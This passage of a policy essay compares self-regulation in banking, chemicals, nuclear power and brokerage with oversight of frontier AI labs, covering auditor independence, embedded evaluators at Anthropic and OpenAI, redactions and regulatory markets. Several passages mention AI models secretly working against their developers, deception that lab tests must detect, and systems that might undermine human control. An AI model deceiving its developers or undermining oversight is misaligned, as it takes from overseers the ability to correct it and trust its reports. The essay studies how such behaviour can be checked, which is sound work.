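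However, Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not significantly change, so the banks don't seem to have simply edited the numbers. The bias was larger for loans made after the reform, so the models apparently became less accurate once capital requirements depended on them. This resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

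This should worry anyone who would let a lab design the test its own model must pass. The bank models that supervisors had approved ranked firms by risk of default better than the others did, but their estimates of that risk were too low overall. A lab's test could likewise rank models correctly by danger and still make all of them look safer than they are, even if everyone at the lab is honest.

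The reform also favoured large banks. Building the models was expensive, and only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample did so. Those 45 increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Some of that lending may have been useful, but the study does not compare its benefits with the weaker protection from losses. A later agreement, Basel III, limits how far banks can use their own models to reduce the capital they must hold.

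### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They told companies which safety and environmental programmes to have, but each company decided how much pollution to cut. A company could comply with the code on waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for falling short. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The White House accord has a similar design, except that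 it uses outside auditors.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members improved faster than other chemical companies. King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to the more dangerous chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

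Members polluted more than similar non-members when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down.

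The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. The association could have truthfully announced great progress by its members, even though non-members were doing at least as well. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24% fall in the most serious class of process safety events, but without a comparison with non-members, that doesn't show that the programme caused the fall. If AI labs announce better safety scores after signing the accord, it will be even harder to tell whether the accord caused the improvement, because nearly all the leading American labs signed and there are few left to compare them with.

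In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that King and Lenox's method could make the programme look worse than it is, because companies that struggle to cut pollution may be keener to join so they can learn from others. To correct for this, they used factors that influence whether a company joins but should not directly affect a particular plant's pollution, such as strict pollution rules at the company's other plants. They still found no reduction in members' pollution relative to output. In some tests, members' toxic air pollution was 7–9% higher than it would have been outside the programme.

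Yet in a separate study of 2,963 plants, the same researchers calculated that membership in the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69% (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013).

The likeliest explanation is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear much of the cost of pollution. Companies will use good advice on avoiding accidents without anyone forcing them. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, offer a similar reason for their finding that compulsory outside certification, which began in 2005, had no significant effect on accidents. They also cite evidence that members' pollution fell faster than other companies' after certification began. Outside checks may therefore matter most for harms that a company doesn't pay for itself. (They found no significant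 effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010 either, so the early gains may have faded, or non-members may have caught up.)

The programme did seem to protect its members' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company also harmed others, and that this harm grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had its own regulatory body. This complicates a common argument for self-regulation, that a shared reputation gives companies a reason to keep each other safe. If such a body makes the public less likely to blame the whole industry for one company's accident, companies have less of that reason to keep each other safe.

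### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO writes standards for running a plant well, and it inspects and rates each plant. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants.

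The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of industry self-regulation that worked. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, a scholar who studied INPO closely, found it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979.

Several conditions helped:

- **Peer pressure.** Chief executives learned their plants' ratings in front of other chief executives. They also had good reason to care about each other's plants, because another meltdown anywhere in the country might have closed all of them.
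- **Insurance.** The companies insure their plants through a body that they own together, and it takes INPO's ratings into account in setting premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs its owner money before anything goes wrong.
- **Little competition.** Most of these companies had local monopolies and government-approved prices when INPO began. They lost nothing by telling each other about their mistakes.
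- **A regulator with the power to close plants.** Rees called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Almost every company joined at once, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is a general difficulty in concentrated industries. The commission also tightened its own rules after the accident, and plant owners earned more when their reactors ran without interruption, so both may have contributed to the improvement.

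INPO also keeps its inspection reports confidential. This makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but people who live near a plant can't read what the inspectors thought of it. Confidentiality is easier to accept when a public regulator also inspects the plant and can close it.

### FINRA and the money question

FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, is the closest existing model for Google's proposed FARO. Its money comes mainly from the firms it oversees, but membership is generally compulsory, so a firm can't escape a strict rule by resigning.

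FINRA has more staff to oversee brokers than the SEC could easily afford, and it disciplines firms and individuals regularly. But it has also missed very large frauds. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that it had missed several chances to investigate the financier Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars. The SEC missed chances to stop Stanford too, so the failure doesn't show that a government agency would have done better.

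Researchers cannot easily measure FINRA's effect as they measured Responsible Care's, because no other national body oversees similar brokers in a different way. FINRA's history is better evidence that such a body can last and do routine work than that it makes investors safer.

### What the better cases had in common

These are only five cases, and they differ in too many ways to prove which condition mattered most. But some popular explanations fit them badly.

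Both the successes and the failures involved experts. Boeing's engineers identified the dangers of MCAS, and the banks charged more interest on their riskier loans. The companies had the right information in both cases, but their regulators acted on less accurate information. INPO's inspectors were also experts, but they judged other companies' plants.

Government approval was not enough either. German supervisors examined every bank model before allowing its use, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Both regulators reviewed material that the companies had prepared and did not see the evidence that would have changed their decisions.

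Incentives explain more of the difference in results. A bad INPO rating embarrasses a nuclear plant's owner and loses it money, while a chemical company that set itself an easy target lost nothing. A bank that gave a low estimate of its risk could hold less capital. Boeing's authorised employees had more reason to fear for their careers if they reported a problem than if they stayed silent.

Companies also behaved better when they would have suffered the harm themselves. Responsible Care apparently reduced accidents at members' own plants but not the pollution that drifted over their neighbours. A lab has stronger reasons to stop thieves from copying its model, because it would lose a valuable product, than to stop the model from helping a stranger make a weapon, because most of the victims would not be its customers or shareholders. A regulator with few staff should probably watch risks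 to outsiders more closely.

### Where frontier AI differs

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies. Six signed the White House accord, few enough that each would notice if another stopped taking part. A disaster at one lab could also lead to strict laws for all of them, as another meltdown might have for reactor owners.

But the labs compete much harder than electricity companies did. A plant manager in Ohio could tell one in Georgia exactly how an operator had nearly caused an accident. A lab that did the same might reveal how it trains its models. In this respect the labs are more like Boeing, which was racing Airbus and kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

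AI also changes much faster than nuclear power, banking or aviation. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspector can return to the same plant and see whether staff have fixed a fault. German supervisors wanted three years of internal use before approving a bank's model, and the FAA spent almost a decade on the MAX-7. A frontier model is out of date within months. An INPO for AI would have to inspect how a lab works more than any particular model, because the model may have been replaced by the next visit.

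A bigger difficulty is that AI labs' estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to check. Every year, banks find out which borrowers defaulted, and the German study used data on tens of thousands of lending relationships to show that the banks' estimates were too low. Chemical plants have to report their emissions, and King and Lenox say that research like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No similar record of AI catastrophes exists to compare with the labs' predictions. If a lab's estimate were 25% too low, or even ten times too low, years could pass without a catastrophe that revealed the error.

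The same lack of data makes insurance less useful for AI. An insurer can charge more for a reactor with a poor rating because it has some idea of what poor ratings lead to. It could estimate the cost of an AI agent breaking into a company's network, since that has already happened, but it would be guessing at the cost of an engineered pandemic and could not pay all the claims anyway.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and Boeing changed the software before the planes flew again. A lab can switch off a model on its own computers, but not the copies that people have downloaded or stolen, so regulators who rely on correcting mistakes after the first accident may be unable to do so.

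Three Mile Island frightened the country and ruined a reactor but caused no immediate deaths, and the industry founded INPO before the end of the year. The attack on Hugging Face may have been a similar warning for AI. The labs have since promised to hire auditors, but they have not given an outside regulator the power to shut down a dangerous model.

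## Which safeguards let companies contribute without controlling the result?

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, so the auditor will depend on the company for money and information. Officials who write rules also need information from the labs, and some may hope to work at one later. Several safeguards can reduce this dependence while still letting companies contribute what they know.

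### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence that it matters who picks and pays an auditor comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private firm every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

This system had sensible formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that could cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests auditors often skipped measurements.

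Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
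4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. The plants they audited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

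Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to have come from attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the parts support each other. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks could still take a bribe, and an auditor who needs the plant to rehire them would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

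### From factories to frontier models

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The incentive to be lenient, though, is much the same in AI. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a lab and has a 40% chance of losing the contract if it writes a harsh report. Honesty costs it $2 million on average. If an agency assigns and pays the auditor, honesty costs it nothing. Now add a 20% chance that another team repeats the test, and suppose the auditor would lose a licence worth $20 million if that team found a false result. A false report now costs $4 million on average. (These figures are invented.)

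Repeating the test is the hardest part of the Gujarat audits to copy for AI. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same way as the auditors, typically about ten days later. AI has no such standard measurement for the risk that people lose control of a model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, so two honest evaluators could reach different answers. A second team could still repeat an automated hacking test, provided the lab kept a copy of the exact model the first team tested.

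Only a handful of organisations have the skills to assess a frontier lab, whereas the Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. If an agency assigned AI evaluators at random, a biosecurity specialist might have to check a model for signs of deception. The agency could instead draw at random from a short list of qualified evaluators for each subject.

In Gujarat, the law set the pollution limits, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on more accurate reports. Under the White House accord, each lab writes its own standards and nobody can punish a breach. Copying the Gujarat system would make it harder for a lab to buy a lenient audit, but it wouldn't oblige the lab to fix the problems an honest audit found.

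### Evaluators inside the labs

Even an honest auditor can miss a danger if the lab doesn't show it the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example. The attack happened during development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it. An evaluator inside the lab can test earlier versions and check whether the lab's monitoring covers everything its models do.

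In October 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun working there with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the six-member team's reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information could help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to study it and publish their conclusions.

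On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar programme with four organisations. The table shows what the evaluators at both labs are examining.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Anthropic can redact sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developer | It needs confirmation before publishing what employees say |
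| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

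In September, Sam Altman pledged to give evaluators the same access as an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot with Transluce much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant them any additional access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

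Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that staff had switched off a safety monitor for a week and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

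The limit on what Transluce can publish may matter more. Its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model, the kind of model outsiders know least about, but they can't publish anything they learn about it. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management but not a public authority.

### What a redaction can hide

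METR's work at Anthropic shows how a company can control the evidence while outsiders draw the conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, held around fifteen interviews there and reviewed internal data between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

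Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter on 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

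Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the report, since faster rivals could make AI more dangerous, but this is a weaker reason to withhold the report from every public body. A law could require the lab to show government specialists the full report in confidence. They could then tell legislators whether the evidence supported METR's conclusion.

Evaluators also have reasons to be gentle with companies. For an earlier assessment of four companies, METR let any of them withdraw silently and have information about them removed. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That might be normal editing, but METR also tried not to invite safety comparisons between companies,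 and a regulator would have wanted those comparisons.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to the labs, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The last problem has a simple legal remedy, and Amodei himself wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. The social ties are harder to deal with, because an evaluator who sits beside a lab's engineers every day will learn things that an outsider would miss but may also come to share their assumptions.

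Still, METR has criticised Anthropic's work before. After reviewing part of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. It also listed the differences between the two, so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

### Regulatory markets

A private body could write the detailed rules itself instead of auditing against a government's rules. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the goal, license private regulators to work out how to meet it, and require every company to buy the services of one of them.

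For self-driving cars, for example, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might require long tests in simulators, while another monitored cars on the road. The regulators would compete to meet the limit at a lower cost, and the government would withdraw a regulator's licence if the companies it oversaw had too many accidents. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a public agency and change tests quickly.

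The main objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, much as Gujarat's plants did with certified auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results. That is feasible for cars, because accidents are frequent, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator oversees three labs, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance that none of them causes one in five years is 86%. A strict regulator that reduced each lab's annual risk to 0.1% would probably have the same clean record, and the government could not tell the two apart from their results.

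Assigning labs to regulators at random would stop them from shopping around, but it would also remove the competition for customers that is supposed to make the market work. The Gujarat experiment suggests another form of competition, in which the government could assign the labs and give more work to the regulators whose results best matched repeat tests. Regulators would then profit from accuracy, at least on risks that a second team can measure.

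American states, including California, have taken up the related idea of independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a state approves to check AI developers. An early version of California state senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 bill, SB 813, would also have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Such a defence gives careful companies a reason to seek certification, but it also gives developers more reason to choose a lenient certifier, and a victim could lose a case because of that choice.

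Regulatory markets would make governments less dependent on the labs for technical knowledge, which reduces the risk of information capture. But companies could try to capture the private regulators, which Wei and colleagues list as a separate route of industry influence. They recommend funding such bodies independently of industry.

### A public-interest group with equal rights

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed including a public-interest group in the regulatory process alongside the company and its regulator, which they called tripartism. The group would receive all the information the regulator had and take part in its negotiations with the company. It would also have the same power as the regulator to enforce the rules in court.

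A company could then no longer get its way by persuading only the regulator, because the group would see a weak deal and could challenge it. The company might try to win over the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the role. A group that became too friendly with industry could lose its place.

One safeguard is to let outside groups attend the meetings where companies comment on draft rules. The EU, for example, would have let a human rights group into the labs' closed workshops on the code of practice. If a company had argued there that discrimination was not a systemic risk, the group could have answered before the chairs changed the draft.

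Some evidence for this approach comes from American workplaces, where a workers' representative has a legal right to accompany a government safety inspector. In *Enforcing OSHA* (1991), the economist David Weil found that unionised factories received more inspections, closer scrutiny and higher penalties than others. This suggests that an organised group can make a regulator enforce rules more firmly, though it is only indirect evidence about who should help write them.

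An AI lab can't safely give every campaign group its security plans or the details of a test for biological weapons. A few representatives with security clearance could read them, but they couldn't tell their own members what they had read.

It is also unclear which group should represent the public. A group worried mainly about loss of control would have pressed for different changes to the EU's code than one worried mainly about discrimination. Giving both a seat would be fairer but slower. Each would also need money to hire specialists who could understand the documents that it and the regulator receive.

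### Jobs, shares and donations

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to people who might gain personally from pleasing a company. US law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. It also bars them for life from representing someone else before the government on a specific case they handled personally. They can usually take a job with a company involved in that case right away, however, and the lifetime ban generally doesn't cover rules that apply to a whole industry. An official could write a rule for frontier labs and later lobby for one of them on the same rule, although senior officials must wait a year before contacting their old agency.

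Research on regulators who leave for private-sector jobs has produced mixed findings. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show off their skills. A long ban on industry jobs might therefore remove a reason to work hard as well as a reason to be lenient.

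Wei and colleagues recommend stricter conflict-of-interest reviews, training in AI for the officials who run them, and better pay and working conditions for regulators. Better pay reduces regulators' temptation to leave without banning them from doing so.

Evaluators have different rules about taking money from AI companies and their employees. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows such donations and discloses that in 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, with no conditions attached. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and a critical report could look like a favour to Anthropic even if the donors simply care about safety. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another evaluator, for more than $5 billion, and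 thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

None of these rules prevents cultural capture, for which Wei and colleagues' table of remedies offers nothing except more research.

### A record of who changed the text

A rule-maker can also publish every draft of a rule, noting who asked for each important change and why. In California, these notes might have named the groups that wanted legislators to remove mandatory audits from SB 53. In Europe, they could have shown whether a company, a government or one of the chairs first suggested making the assessment of discrimination optional.

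A 1993 American executive order similarly requires government agencies to identify the changes they made to a draft regulation at the suggestion of the White House's regulatory review office. The Government Accountability Office later found that agencies did not always make the source of a change clear, so somebody probably needs to check such records.

A public record would make private lobbying riskier for companies and help investigators apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The record could also clear a company of suspicion. If a lab pointed out that a test in the draft was impossible to run and the drafter fixed it, readers could see that the lab had improved the rule.

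Companies could hide their role from the record by asking a trade association or a friendly academic to make their proposal. The record would also miss influence from before the first draft, such as anything the labs did to make their own safety frameworks the starting point for SB 53. And a company might raise fewer honest technical objections if its rivals could read them. Drafters could reduce that problem by publishing the proposed wording and the general reason for it, but not confidential details.

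### Paying for independent expertise

Even a complete record of industry's arguments is of little use to officials who can't tell which are right, but governments can pay outside specialists to check them. METR already receives some money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI.

Wei and colleagues also recommend funding academics independently of industry and giving them access to computing power and data. An academic who can run experiments without a company's help has less reason to avoid questions the company dislikes. Such support would weaken the labs' influence over universities and give public-interest groups people to consult.

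Governments that fund evaluators can also put pressure on them. A government that wants its companies to beat China's might cut a critical evaluator's funding, or choose one that rarely criticises anybody. A fund that paid evaluators would be harder to threaten if it had its own board and several years' money in advance. Governments could finance it through taxes or a compulsory fee on the labs, as long as the labs had no say in who received the money.

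Funding also can't replace access. METR relies on the labs for large amounts of free "tokens", the units they use to measure and charge for their models' work. A grant could pay for these, so METR wouldn't depend on a company's generosity. But to get access to an unreleased model, METR would still need the lab's consent or a legal right.
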